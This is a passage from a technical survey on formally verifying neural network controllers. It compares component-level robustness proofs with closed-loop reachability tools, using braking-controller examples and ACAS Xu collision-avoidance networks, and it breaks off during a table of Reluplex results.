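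where $\Delta$ is the minimum safe distance. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, met the same difficulty on the input side, because it is hard to express as constraints which images a camera network should handle. Seshia's group has derived constraints on a network's inputs from system requirements, but it uses them to decide where to search for counterexamples and doesn't regard them as a specification of the network.

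The premise includes the word "rarely" because it has exceptions. The braking network has two inputs and a simple plant, so one can state exactly when it must brake. The ACAS Xu networks imitate lookup tables, which specify far more than a typical training set does. The premise is most convincing for networks that process camera images.

### Robust networks that crash and faulty networks that don't

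Network A is locally robust at a gap of 40 m. This is easy to prove because the network does nothing at 35 m, 40 m or 45 m, but doing nothing is wrong over that whole range.

B, however, is not robust at 60 m, because it coasts at 60.1 m and brakes fully at 59.9 m, as it should. Any controller that chooses between two commands has such a boundary. If we required robustness at every input, only a network that always issued the same command would pass.

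*Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) reports a similar result in more realistic driving software. A search for perception errors that make a simulated car fail found some that looked benign by the usual measures of perception quality. Because the search was deliberate, it doesn't show how often such errors occur in traffic. It does show that keeping perception errors small by those measures doesn't guarantee safe driving.

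Many errors have no consequences. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety argument for perception components, gives the example of a network failing to detect a vehicle, which may be hazardous if the vehicle is close but harmless if it is far away. Only hazardous errors count in its safety argument. The kind of error also matters. According to *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), a false alarm can cause unwanted braking, whereas a missed object can keep the car from braking when it should.

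Similarly, Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018) point out in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* that not every adversarial example (an input altered slightly to fool a network) leads to harm. Some researchers have therefore changed the definition. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes work in which the attacker alters the scene, for instance by moving an object. A renderer turns the scene into an image, and the input counts as adversarial only if the whole system then violates its specification. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) likewise counts an attack as successful only if the wrong prediction affects later components and leads to a system failure. By this criterion, the hole in B is harmless in the loop with a period of 0.1 s.

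Whether the defect is harmless depends on the set of initial states. Suppose a lorry pulls out and stops 15 m ahead of the car, which is travelling at 28 m/s. The car needs 49 m to stop, so no controller can prevent the collision, but full braking would reduce the impact speed to about 23 m/s, and B doesn't brake. The component-level check did find a real defect, but it lies outside the scenario for which we asked whether the car was safe.

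### Dynamics, timing and accumulated error

B computes the same function in both loops, so no property of that function can distinguish the safe loop from the unsafe one. What separates them is a time budget. Let $T$ be the control period and $D$ the delay between a reading and the response of the brakes. In the worst case, braking starts with $60-30(T+D)$ m left, and this must be at least 56.25 m. Hence

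$$T+D\ \le\ 0.125\ \text{s}.$$

A period of 0.1 s leaves only 0.025 s for the delay. If the delay lasts a full period, as Clavière and colleagues assume, B would crash even with a period of 0.1 s, again at up to 6 m/s.

A busy processor can use up the budget too. In *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, Xu, Ganguli and colleagues study control tasks that share a processor and sometimes miss their deadlines. When a task is late, the system commonly holds the previous command. If B's computation is late just when it should start braking, the car coasts for another 0.1 s and travels 3 m further, which may cause a crash. A late computation does no harm if the car is already braking, because the held command is "brake".

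Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should stop requiring every component to be perfect. They allow tasks to miss some deadlines and bound how far the combined imperfections can push the system from its ideal trajectory. They point out that a proof of stability doesn't provide this bound, because a stable system may swerve out of its lane before it eventually returns to its target.

Small errors can also add up. Take again the plant $x'=u$, and suppose a verifier has proved that the network's command is always within 0.01 of $-x$. Over one control period the state changes from $x$ to

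$$(1-T)\,x+T e,\qquad |e|\le 0.01,$$

where $e$ is the network's error. With $T=0.5$ s, each period halves the effect of earlier errors, and a state that starts at 0 never strays further than 0.01. With $T=2.5$ s, the factor $1-T$ is −1.5, so the effect of every error grows by half in each later period. After ten periods the state may be 2.8 away from 0. The bound of 0.01 on the network's error is equally true in both cases.

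### The case for verifying the network alone

Component-level verification has real advantages, and some of them survive the argument better than others.

A proof about the network alone needs no plant model, which is a considerable advantage because an adequate model is often unavailable. Tran and Xiang think it unreasonable to expect a formal model of the environment around a vehicle with learned perception, and say that developers have at best simulators, generative models and recorded data. Some networks aren't part of a control loop at all. Seshia and colleagues mention a network used to decide loan applications, where the network is the entire system under analysis. If a verifier proves that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal, it has proved that property of the whole system.

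A proof about a controller network only partly establishes that the system is safe, because somebody has to choose the property to prove. Suppose the property is that the network brakes whenever the distance to an obstacle is below 20 m. This is adequate up to about 18 m/s if the brakes achieve 8 m/s², but only up to about 13 m/s if a wet road halves that figure. Both speeds ignore any delay before braking starts. Choosing 20 m therefore involves an assumption about the plant, even if nobody writes it down. A plant model at least makes the assumption explicit, so that others can criticise it.

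Network-level analysis also handles larger networks than closed-loop analysis does. In 2020, Tran and Xiang reported network-level analyses of image classifiers with up to hundreds of millions of parameters, while the controllers in the closed-loop proofs they cited had between 50 and 200 neurons. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) still calls scalability the central obstacle for closed-loop tools. Its method shows one reason, because it represents the loop as a graph with a separate copy of the network for every time step. The cruise control network, with 100 units and 50 decisions, would contribute 5,000 units to that graph.

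But even for a classifier with 138 million parameters, a robustness proof only covers its outputs for a particular set of images, not the path of a car. This objection is therefore a good reason to verify networks separately where closed-loop tools can't handle them, but not to treat the result as a proof of system safety. The difference in scale may also shrink, since Akinwande and colleagues apply the GPU methods of network verifiers to the whole loop and report significant improvements over earlier tools.

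A proof about a network remains valid in every machine that contains the network, whereas a closed-loop proof may stop applying as soon as someone fits different brakes. But the network proof may not be useful in every machine. For example, B's input-output behaviour is good enough with one control period and leads to a crash with the other. Reuse works much better if engineers also prove which plants the network property is sufficient for. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with a network that chooses antibiotic doses. Its system proof leaves the rates at which a patient absorbs and eliminates the drug as symbols, so the same specification serves different patients once their values are filled in. Sirman and colleagues report that existing verifiers do not support this kind of generalisation.

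Faults are easier to locate when the network is verified alone than when the whole system is. A counterexample from a network verifier consists of one input and one wrong output, so a developer knows where to retrain. A failed closed-loop proof may yield only the answer "unknown", and even a real crash involves a long series of decisions, any of which may have been the mistake. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents a tool that can list all the regions of the input space where a network breaks its requirement, rather than single counterexamples, which helps with retraining or with building a fallback controller.

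This advantage depends on checking the right property. A developer who checks "brake below 20 m" on B will repair the hole, but with a period of 0.2 s the car will still crash. Component-level checks are often the simpler way to find a fault, but system-level checks can locate faults too. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) presents ReachECO, which uses failed closed-loop proofs to work out where the controller's commands need correcting, builds the corrections into the controller, and verifies the loop again.

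Finally, engineering standards certify items separately, so a supplier can provide evidence about its own item without analysing the whole aircraft. But under those standards, an item's requirements are supposed to come from the system's requirements. If nobody has shown why the system needs a given degree of robustness, a robustness proof covers only the later part of the process, which is checking the item against its requirements. Clavière and colleagues drop the item level and verify the whole loop. *The missing link* keeps the item level and bases its requirements on the errors that are hazardous for the vehicle. The second approach fits existing practice better, and the argument for certifying items separately holds wherever developers can derive such requirements.

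### A network property that does imply safety

A proof about the network can help show that a system is safe, but it is insufficient without a link to the system. Seshia and colleagues say that large systems will need modular reasoning, and they call for ways to connect system specifications with component specifications. Teuber and colleagues write that network-level analysis alone cannot justify the safety of a controlled system. They then use such analysis to prove safety for unlimited time, by deriving the network property from a proof about the plant.

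In the braking example, the link follows from the condition given earlier for a car that must stop before a wall. Let $g$ be the gap and $v$ the speed, at most 30 m/s, and assume again that the brakes respond at once. With a braking rate of 8 m/s² and no acceleration, that condition lets the car coast for another period only if $g-vT\ge v^2/16$. The network must therefore brake in every state where the car can still stop but waiting for one more period would be too late:

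$$g\ge\frac{v^2}{16}\quad\text{and}\quad g-vT<\frac{v^2}{16}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\text{brake}.$$

By the same invariant as before, a car that can stop at the start then never hits the obstacle, however long the run.

With a period of 0.1 s and a speed of 30 m/s, the rule requires braking at any gap from 56.25 m up to 59.25 m. A fails the check. B passes at every speed up to 30 m/s despite its hole, because a car going faster than 25 m/s needs more than 39 m to stop, so the rule doesn't require braking at gaps below 20 m. With a period of 0.2 s, the upper limit rises to 62.25 m, and B fails because it doesn't brake at 61 m. A verifier can check the rule on the network alone, but the 16 in the rule comes from the brakes, and the period $T$ comes from the controller's clock.

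## How do tools verify the network and the physical system together?

Closed-loop tools analyze the network and the plant together, so they don't need a rule like the one for the braking network, which came from a separate proof about the plant. They start from the set of initial states and compute an over-approximation of the set of states the loop can reach.

Many tools build on a scheme that Xiang and Johnson (2018) set out in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems*, when few verification methods covered a network inside a control loop. The scheme alternates between calculating which commands the network can issue from the current states and which states the plant can reach under those commands. They wanted it to work for any activation function because control engineers often used smooth ones, such as tanh and the sigmoid $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$,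 while most network verifiers handled only ReLU.

### One control period at a time

Let $\tilde R_k$ be a set that contains every state in which the loop can be at time $kT$, when the controller takes a reading. The tool starts with the initial set, $\tilde R_0=I$, and repeats four steps:

1. It bounds the network's output over $\tilde R_k$. The result is a set $U_k$ that contains every command the network can issue.
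2. It encloses the plant's motion during the whole control period, from every state in $\tilde R_k$ and with every command in $U_k$ held constant.
3. It checks whether this enclosure overlaps the unsafe set $E$. If it does, the tool either answers "unknown" or tries again with tighter sets.
4. It encloses the states at the end of the period and uses the result as $\tilde R_{k+1}$.

The cruise control benchmark takes 50 rounds. To verify that the system reaches a goal, the tool checks whether some enclosure lies entirely inside the goal region.

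Clavière and colleagues prove by induction that a procedure of this kind is sound. Suppose $\tilde R_k$ contains every state reachable at time $kT$, which is true for $k=0$. Any real run of the system is then in $\tilde R_k$ at time $kT$, and its command is in $U_k$ because step 1 misses no command. The run therefore stays inside the enclosure from step 2 for the whole period and ends in $\tilde R_{k+1}$. The assumption then holds for $k+1$, and so for every later period. If none of the enclosures overlaps $E$, no run enters $E$ within the time horizon, even between readings.

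The proof assumes only that step 1 misses no command and that steps 2 and 4 miss no state, so developers can combine any sound network method with any sound plant method. Xiang and Johnson likewise note that switching between a discrete-time and a continuous-time plant model changes only the algorithm's plant routine.

### Losing the link between state and command

Step 2, as written, combines every state with every command. An earlier example showed how much harm this can do, and a version of it with a ReLU network shows how to repair it. Let

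$$x_{k+1}=x_k+u_k,\qquad u_k=-0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_k)+0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_k).$$

The network computes $u=-0.5x$ exactly, so the state halves at every step.

If $x$ starts in $[-1,1]$ and the tool keeps only the command's range, $[-0.5,0.5]$, the interval for $x$ again becomes 58 times as wide after ten steps. A better network verifier would not narrow it, because the command's range is already exact.

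Suppose that the tool instead encloses each ReLU between two parallel lines, as zonotope methods do. Over $[-1,1]$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ then equals $x/2+1/4$ with an error of at most 1/4, and the whole network becomes

$$u=-0.5x+e,\qquad |e|\le 0.25.$$

This gives a looser bound on the command alone than before, since it allows $u$ to be anywhere between −0.75 and 0.75. But in the loop, $x+u=0.5x+e$, which is never larger than 0.75 in size, so the interval now shrinks by a quarter at each step.

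A parabola fits the ReLU more closely than a line. Over $[-1,1]$,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac12x+\tfrac1{16}\quad\text{with an error of at most } \tfrac1{16}.$$

In $u$ the two squares cancel, and the error $e$ falls to at most 1/16.

| What the tool keeps about $u$ | Bound on $x$ after one step | After ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Its range only | ±1.5 | ±58 |
| A line in $x$ plus an error | ±0.75 | ±0.056 |
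| A parabola in $x$ plus an error | ±0.5625 | ±0.003 |
| The exact function | ±0.5 | ±0.001 |

With one state variable, the tool can keep only the interval at the end of each step without losing precision. With several variables, it must also keep the relationships between them from one period to the next to avoid the wrapping effect. Closed-loop tools differ mainly in how they represent these relationships mathematically.

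### Taylor models and linear bounds

One option is to write everything in terms of the initial state. After $k$ periods, each state variable is a polynomial in the initial values plus an error interval, in other words a Taylor model. Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, give the rules for calculating with them. For two Taylor models $(p_1,I_1)$ and $(p_2,I_2)$, the sum is $(p_1+p_2,\ I_1+I_2)$ and the product is

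$$\big(p_1p_2,\ \ B(p_1)\,I_2+B(p_2)\,I_1+I_1I_2\big),$$

where $B(p)$ is an interval that contains all values of $p$.

Because the polynomials add up symbolically, terms can cancel. Take the controller $u=-\tanh(x/2)$ for $x$ in $[-1,1]$. Its Taylor model is

$$u=-\tfrac12x+\tfrac1{24}x^3+e,\qquad |e|\le 0.0038,$$

so the next state is $x/2+x^3/24+e$, which is at most 0.546 in size. The exact limit is 0.538, whereas adding separate ranges gives 1.462.

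Error intervals never cancel, and multiplication enlarges them especially quickly. For example, the drag term in the cruise control benchmark contains the square of the speed. If the speed is $30+0.1\alpha$, with $\alpha$ in $[-1,1]$ and an error of ±0.01, its square has an error of about ±0.6. When the error interval grows too large, Le and colleagues use shrink wrapping, which absorbs the interval into the polynomial part by enlarging that part slightly. Later terms can then cancel the absorbed error.

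Verisig 2.0 and POLAR propagate Taylor models through the network layer by layer. Verisig 2.0 handles networks with smooth activations, because a Taylor expansion needs derivatives and ReLU has no derivative at zero. POLAR also handles ReLU, because it uses Bernstein polynomials, which need only the function's values at evenly spaced points.

CROWN-Reach does the same with linear functions. According to Sasaki and colleagues, it uses CROWN and α-CROWN to bound each command above and below by linear functions of the state, then combines these bounds symbolically with Taylor models of the plant from Flow\*. The network part runs on a GPU and the plant part runs on several processor cores in parallel. CROWN-Reach inherits α,β-CROWN's support for ReLU, tanh and sigmoid activations and for connections that skip layers.

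The best lines for the loop are not always the best ones for the network. For the ReLU network above, one valid lower bound is

$$u\ \ge\ -0.75x-0.25.$$

This bound allows $u$ to be as low as −1, although its true minimum is −0.5. But it gives $x+u\ge 0.25x-0.25\ge-0.5$, and −0.5 is the exact minimum of the next state. A tool that propagates bounds through the whole loop at once, as Akinwande and colleagues do, can in principle choose slopes that tighten the bound on the next state rather than on the command $u$.

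### Polynomial zonotopes

CORA keeps the link with polynomial zonotopes, which extend ordinary zonotopes by letting the weights multiply one another. A polynomial zonotope has the form

$$\Big\{\,c+\sum_{i}\Big(\prod_{l}\alpha_l^{E_{li}}\Big)g_i+\sum_j\beta_j h_j\ :\ -1\le\alpha_l\le 1,\ -1\le\beta_j\le1\,\Big\},$$

where $c$ is the centre, the $g_i$ and $h_j$ are generators, and the whole numbers $E_{li}$ are exponents. If every product consists of a single $\alpha_l$ to the first power, the set is an ordinary zonotope.

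The points $(\alpha,\alpha^2)$ for $\alpha$ in $[-1,1]$ form a piece of a parabola, which is a simple example of a polynomial zonotope. Its centre is $(0,0)$, and its generators are $(1,0)$ with exponent 1 and $(0,1)$ with exponent 2. An ordinary zonotope is always convex, so it could only enclose this curve in a larger area.

The factors $\alpha_l$ represent the dependencies. If the state and the command both contain $\alpha_1$, the tool treats them as varying together and computes sums and products of such sets exactly. The factors $\beta_j$ mostly represent approximation errors. This format can therefore represent the parabola in the table above without further loss.

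Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA encloses ReLU, sigmoid and tanh layers in this way and automatically refines its approximation of individual neurons when a tighter result is needed. Many operations on polynomial zonotopes take polynomial time, but the number of terms grows with each layer and each period, so tools must merge small terms into the error part from time to time.

Tools still have to approximate each neuron's activation function with a polynomial, and for smooth activations most have used Taylor polynomials. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows that these can fail when a neuron's input $z$ has a wide range. The Taylor series of the sigmoid around zero converges only for $|z|<\pi$, because the function becomes infinite at the imaginary number $i\pi$. If $z$ ranges over $[-4,4]$,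 raising the polynomial's degree therefore makes the approximation worse.

Chebyshev polynomials avoid the problem because they fit the whole interval rather than a single point. They match the function at several places that lie closer together near the ends. Xie and Alanwar give these largest errors for the sigmoid on $[-4,4]$:

| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
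| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |

The gains are much smaller when the network runs in a loop with the physical system. Xie and Alanwar changed only the type of polynomial, kept the degree at 4, and measured how large an initial set each version could handle. For a cart on a spring, steadied by a rotating weight, the Chebyshev version handled initial sets 1.25 to 1.67 times as wide with sigmoid and tanh controllers. The factor was 1.05 for cruise control with a tanh network, and there was no gain with a ReLU controller, because a ReLU network consists of linear pieces. Xie and Alanwar attribute the limited gains to the cap on the number of terms in the set representation, which is the same for both versions.

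Even a small improvement can determine whether the tool proves a property. On an oscillator with a sigmoid in its damping term, the Taylor version could no longer control its error at step 21 of 100 and returned "unknown", while the Chebyshev version proved the property. These proofs apply to a discrete-time model, in which a fixed numerical formula advances the plant from one step to the next. To cover the continuous motion, the tool would also have to bound the formula's error and the plant's motion between steps.

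### Automata, fitted polynomials and integer programs

The first version of Verisig turned the network into something that a hybrid-system tool could already handle. The sigmoid satisfies $\sigma'=\sigma(1-\sigma)$. For a neuron with sum $z$, let $y(t)=\sigma(tz)$. Then

$$y(0)=\tfrac12,\qquad y'=z\,y\,(1-y),\qquad y(1)=\sigma(z).$$

Solving this differential equation for one unit of artificial time gives the neuron's output. For tanh the equation is $y'=z(1-y^2)$ with $y(0)=0$. Verisig builds a hybrid automaton that runs through the layers in sequence while the plant's state is held fixed, connects it to the plant's automaton, and gives the whole system to Flow\*. Because Flow\* tracks both the state and the command, it preserves the dependence between them. The automaton is large, with a variable for every neuron in a layer. ReLU doesn't satisfy an equation of this kind, so the method is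 restricted to sigmoid and tanh.

Sherlock and ReachNN approximate the whole network by one polynomial in its inputs. Sherlock fits the polynomial to sampled outputs by regression, then bounds the largest difference between the polynomial and the network, a step that requires ReLU units. ReachNN builds a Bernstein polynomial from the network's values on a grid and bounds the error using a limit on how steep the network can be, so it works with ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. Both tools pass the polynomial and its error bound to Flow\*, which treats them as an ordinary control law. The size of the network matters less than its number of inputs. A degree-3 Bernstein polynomial needs a grid with four points per input, or 1,024 points for five inputs and over a million for ten.

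NNV uses star sets. A star describes state and command with the same weights $\lambda$, so NNV can compute the exact reachable set when the plant has linear discrete-time dynamics and the network uses ReLU activations. In the halving example, NNV's exact method would split $[-1,1]$ into two stars at zero. Each star then stays on its own side, and the result after ten steps is the true ±0.001. In larger networks, the number of stars can grow with every period. NNV uses CORA's routines for nonlinear plants and over-approximates sigmoid and tanh activations.

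OVERT handles discrete-time plants with ReLU controllers by encoding both in one mixed-integer program. It first bounds each nonlinear function in the plant's equations, such as a sine or a product, between piecewise linear functions. The same variable $x$ appears in the constraints for the plant and the network, so no separate step is needed to connect them. To cover several time steps, the program can include several copies of these constraints, but each copy adds binary variables for the unstable units.

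JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network because each suits its component. Each time the controller samples the plant's state, JuliaReach converts the Taylor model into a zonotope, passes it through the network, and converts the result back into a Taylor model. Both conversions can lose precision, but this approach keeps the calculation for each component simple.

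The eleven tools compare as follows. "Held command" means that a continuous plant receives a constant command during each control period:

| Tool | Form of the link | Activations | Plants | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verisig | Hybrid automaton | Sigmoid, tanh | Nonlinear, hybrid | Held command |
| Verisig 2.0 | Taylor models | Sigmoid, tanh | Nonlinear, hybrid | Held command |
| Sherlock | Fitted polynomial | ReLU | Nonlinear | Held command |
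| ReachNN | Bernstein polynomial | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh | Nonlinear | Held command |
| POLAR | Taylor models | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh | Nonlinear | Held command |
| NNV | Star sets | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh | Linear, nonlinear | Discrete steps or held command |
| OVERT | Integer program | ReLU | Nonlinear | Discrete steps |
| CORA | Polynomial zonotopes | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh | Linear, nonlinear | Held command |
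| CROWN-Reach | Linear bounds with Taylor models | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh | Nonlinear | Held command |
| JuliaReach | Zonotopes with Taylor models | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh | Nonlinear | Held command |
| immrax | Linear bounds in an embedding system | Those that CROWN can bound | Nonlinear | Continuous feedback |

Only the last four entered the 2026 competition.

### Splitting the initial set

All these approximations are more accurate on smaller sets, so a tool that fails on the whole initial set can cut it into pieces and analyse each piece separately. In the halving example, a cut at zero makes the network linear on each half, so any of the symbolic methods is exact there. For smooth functions, halving an interval reduces the error of a straight-line approximation to about a quarter.

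Splitting the initial interval helps even a tool that keeps only the command's range, but it takes many pieces. Each piece still grows by a factor of 1.5 per step, although its centre moves towards zero. The tool needs 58 equal pieces to show that after ten steps the loop is no further from zero than at the start. In the cruise control benchmark, four of the initial values range over an interval, and splitting each into 58 pieces would give more than 11 million combinations.

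A tool can save work by splitting the initial set only along the variables that matter. The lead car's initial position is uncertain by 20 and the two speeds by only 0.2 each, so position is the obvious one to split first. The pieces can be analyzed independently, so CROWN-Reach distributes them over processors and GPUs to run in parallel. Its falsifier is also useful, because splitting cannot prove a false property.

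Splitting also makes a failed proof more informative. If a tool proves safety for 90 of 100 pieces, the loop is safe from all initial states in those 90, and engineers can look for the problem in the other 10.

### Controllers that switch between networks

Some controllers choose from a short list of commands instead of computing a number. VerticalCAS, another of the competition's benchmarks, advises a pilot once per second whether to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Sasaki and colleagues describe it as nine small ReLU networks, one for each possible previous advisory. The network for the previous advisory takes the other aircraft's relative altitude, the climb rate of the pilot's aircraft and the time until the two aircraft are no longer horizontally separated. It computes nine scores, and the highest determines the next advisory. An advisory can allow more than one acceleration.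 After "clear of conflict", for instance, the vertical acceleration may be $-g/8$, 0 or $g/8$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, and a proof has to cover all three.

A polynomial in the state is no help here, because the command jumps from one value to another. Clavière and colleagues instead divide the reachable set into pairs, each consisting of a box of states and one command. For every pair, their method does the following:

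1. It encloses the plant's motion under the pair's command for one period.
2. It picks the network that belongs to this command and computes bounds on its scores over the box. The calculation includes any conversion of the state before it enters the network, such as from coordinates to distances and angles.
3. For each command that could have the best score, it forms a new pair with the box at the end of the period.

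If one command has the best score throughout the box, there is only one new pair. If several commands are possible, the number of pairs grows. Three possible commands at each of ten readings would produce $3^{10}=59{,}049$ pairs.

Each pair records which command is in force, but not which gaps in the box lead to that command. Braking network B from the previous section brakes once the gap is below 60 m. Suppose the car travels at 30 m/s, the network reads the gap every 0.1 s, the brakes respond at once, and the box contains gaps from 58 to 62 m. Both commands are possible in this box, so the tool pairs the whole box with each of them. The "no braking" pair includes a car that coasts at 58 m, although B would brake there. At the next reading that car would be at 55 m, too close to stop, so the tool answers "unknown" even though the loop is safe.

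If the tool first splits the box at 60 m, the problem disappears. The cars between 58 and 60 m brake in time. Those between 60 and 62 m coast for another period, arrive between 57 and 59 m, and still have enough room to brake. For switching controllers, splitting is therefore most useful along the boundaries between commands.

### Working backwards from the unsafe set

The methods so far work forwards from the initial states. Backward reachability works backwards from the unsafe set to find all the states that can lead to it. If the initial set contains none of them, the system is safe.

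With a period of 0.2 s, braking network B crashes from some starting positions, which a backward calculation can identify. At 30 m/s, a crash is unavoidable once the gap is below 56.25 m. B coasts only when the gap is above 60 m, and a coasting car covers 6 m per period, so a reading between 60 and 62.25 m leads to a crash. One period earlier, the dangerous readings are between 66 and 68.25 m, and so on. For a car that starts far away at this speed, 2.25 m out of every 6 m of starting positions lead to a crash. A forward analysis that starts with all positions at once would report only that the unsafe set may be reachable.

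Going backwards through a network is generally harder than going forwards, because each input has only one output, while the same command may come from many separate regions of the input space, and the tool has to find all of them. For a safety proof, the set computed backwards must contain every dangerous state, but it may also contain harmless ones. JuliaReach's library for networks includes both directions.

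To avoid this difficulty, a tool can divide the state space into a finite number of cells. It uses forward reachability to find which cells the system can enter from each cell within one time step, and records these transitions as arrows in a graph. It can then follow the arrows forwards from the starting cells or backwards from the unsafe cells. Since the graph is finite, both searches eventually stop adding cells, and a proof on the graph then holds for unlimited time. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and if the system can enter only a corner of a cell, the tool still has to treat the whole cell as reachable.

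### Continuous actuation

Controllers generally perform better when they take readings more often, but closed-loop proofs become harder. Verifying five seconds of operation takes 50 rounds of the algorithm at 10 readings per second and 5,000 rounds at 1,000 readings per second. Each round adds some over-approximation to the computed reachable set. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) cites studies in which the region a tool could prove safe shrank as the controller ran faster. The paper therefore considers the extreme case, in which the command changes continuously with the state instead of once per control period.

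Their method replaces the network by simpler models that a classical reachability tool can handle. It divides the state space into cells, chooses a time step, and does the following for each cell:

1. It simulates some random runs for one time step and draws a region around their start and end points, with an extra margin.
2. In this region, it fits a linear function of the state to the network's commands.
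3. It bounds the largest differences between the linear function and the network. This is a component-level problem, so a network verifier can confirm the bounds.
4. It analyses the plant with the linear function as its controller and the difference as an unknown disturbance. The system no longer contains a network, and ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues use CORA for this step.
5. It checks that the resulting reachable set stays inside the region for the whole time step. If not, the linear model may be invalid for part of the motion, so the method enlarges the region and starts again.

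The first step uses random simulations only to find a candidate region. The fifth step makes the method sound by using the reachable set to confirm or reject that region. Finally, the method connects the cells into a graph and searches it forwards and backwards.

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues applied the method to an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. They describe it as the first verification method, to their knowledge, for continuously actuated networks. The third step was a bottleneck because existing network verifiers performed poorly on some of the queries that compare a network with a linear function.

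immrax also works with continuous feedback, but without cells. It builds an embedding system, which has two variables for each state variable: the lower and the upper edge of a box. The upper edge only has to move as fast as the fastest state on that edge. Take the plant $x'=u$, a ReLU network that computes $u=-x$, and the box $[-r,r]$. With two parallel lines for each ReLU, the command is $-x$ with an error of at most $r/2$. On the upper edge, where $x=r$, it is therefore at most $-r/2$, so the edge obeys

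$$r'=-\tfrac12 r.$$

One simulation of this equation bounds all runs. After 5 s the box has shrunk from ±1 to ±0.08, while the true range is ±0.007. If the equation used only the range of $u$, the edge would move outwards at speed $r$ and reach ±148. According to Sasaki and colleagues, immrax offers this method with boxes and a newer one with more general flat-sided sets, which it aligns with a linear approximation of the system around one central run.

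The competition's benchmarks specify a command held constant between readings, but immrax analyses them as if the feedback were continuous, which can change the result. In the earlier loop with a period of 2.5 s, deviations grew from one reading to the next, whereas continuous feedback would bring the same plant to zero. The two loops behave similarly at short periods, but proving a property of one does not prove it for the other.

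### Controllers with memory and controllers that optimise

In the loops so far, the network computes its command from the current reading alone. A recurrent network also uses hidden values stored at the previous step, so the same reading can lead to different commands. A tool has to treat these hidden values as part of the state. It can unroll the network into a feedforward one with a copy for each step, but the unrolled network soon becomes too large.

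*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) avoids unrolling by using hybrid zonotopes, which are zonotopes where some weights can only be −1 or 1 and linear equations may connect the weights. Each two-valued weight works like the switch in a mixed-integer program, so a single hybrid zonotope can represent a ReLU exactly.

Their method computes the set of all pairs $(x_1,x_t)$, where $x_1$ is the initial state and $x_t$ is the state at step $t$. Restricting $x_1$ to a given set of initial states gives the forward reachable set, and restricting $x_t$ to the unsafe states gives all the initial states that lead there. In the halving example, the pairs after one step are the points $(x,0.5x)$, so the initial states that end up between 0.2 and 0.3 are those between 0.4 and 0.6.

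For ReLU networks both sets are exact, and Zhang and Xu believe theirs is the first method to compute them together for recurrent networks in a loop. Each unstable unit adds one two-valued weight, four ordinary weights and three equations at every step, so the user can limit the number of two-valued weights. The method then ranks the units by the area of the triangle in their triangle relaxation, keeps those with the largest areas exact and relaxes the others. In a small example with ten hidden neurons, the computed set became steadily smaller as the limit rose. The method assumes that time advances in discrete steps and uses a second recurrent network to represent the plant, so the result is exact for that network but not for the physical process it imitates.

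Some controllers without a neural network raise the same problem. At each reading, an optimal controller searches for the series of commands predicted to minimise an objective function, often by gradient descent, which improves a first guess in small steps. Le and colleagues, who include developers of Verisig, treat each step as one more jump of the system and track its effect with Taylor models. One of their test systems, a cart that balances a pole, has 10 readings per second and eight gradient steps per reading, so a five-second run contains 400 gradient steps. The formula for one of the derivatives has 31,158 terms in its numerator. They keep the plant's Taylor models separate from the optimiser's so that each problem has fewer variables. For the cart and a simplified drone, they verify that the system reaches a small box around its target from a range of initial states.

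## What did each kind of verification find in the ACAS Xu aircraft controller?

Researchers have applied both kinds of verification to a family of neural networks that imitate ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. These networks are real, unlike the braking networks in the earlier examples. When checked on their own, they satisfied most of the properties that researchers specified. Several closed-loop analyses proved them safe in particular encounters, but one found that they can steer an aircraft into a collision.

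### Forty-five networks in place of a table

ACAS Xu tracks another aircraft, the intruder, and advises the aircraft that carries it, the ownship. Its five advisories are "clear of conflict" (do nothing), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The original design looks up the advisory in tables. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, give the tables' size as 120 million grid points with five scores each, or about 2 GB, which may be too much for certified avionics hardware.

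Researchers therefore trained 45 networks to imitate the tables. Each network covers one of the five possible previous advisories and one of nine values, from 0 to 100 s, of the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. It takes as input the distance to the intruder, the intruder's direction and relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units and computes a score for each advisory, and the controller selects the advisory with the lowest score. Together, the 45 networks have about 600,000 weights and biases and take up less than 3 MB.

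The networks are a research prototype that Katz and colleagues describe as a potential replacement for the tables. None of the results below concern a system in service.

### Ten properties of the networks alone

Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties, some on nearly all the networks and others on just one:

| | Situation and required behaviour | Networks proved | Refuted | Timed out |
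|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" is not the worst advisory | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| 3 | Intruder close ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 |
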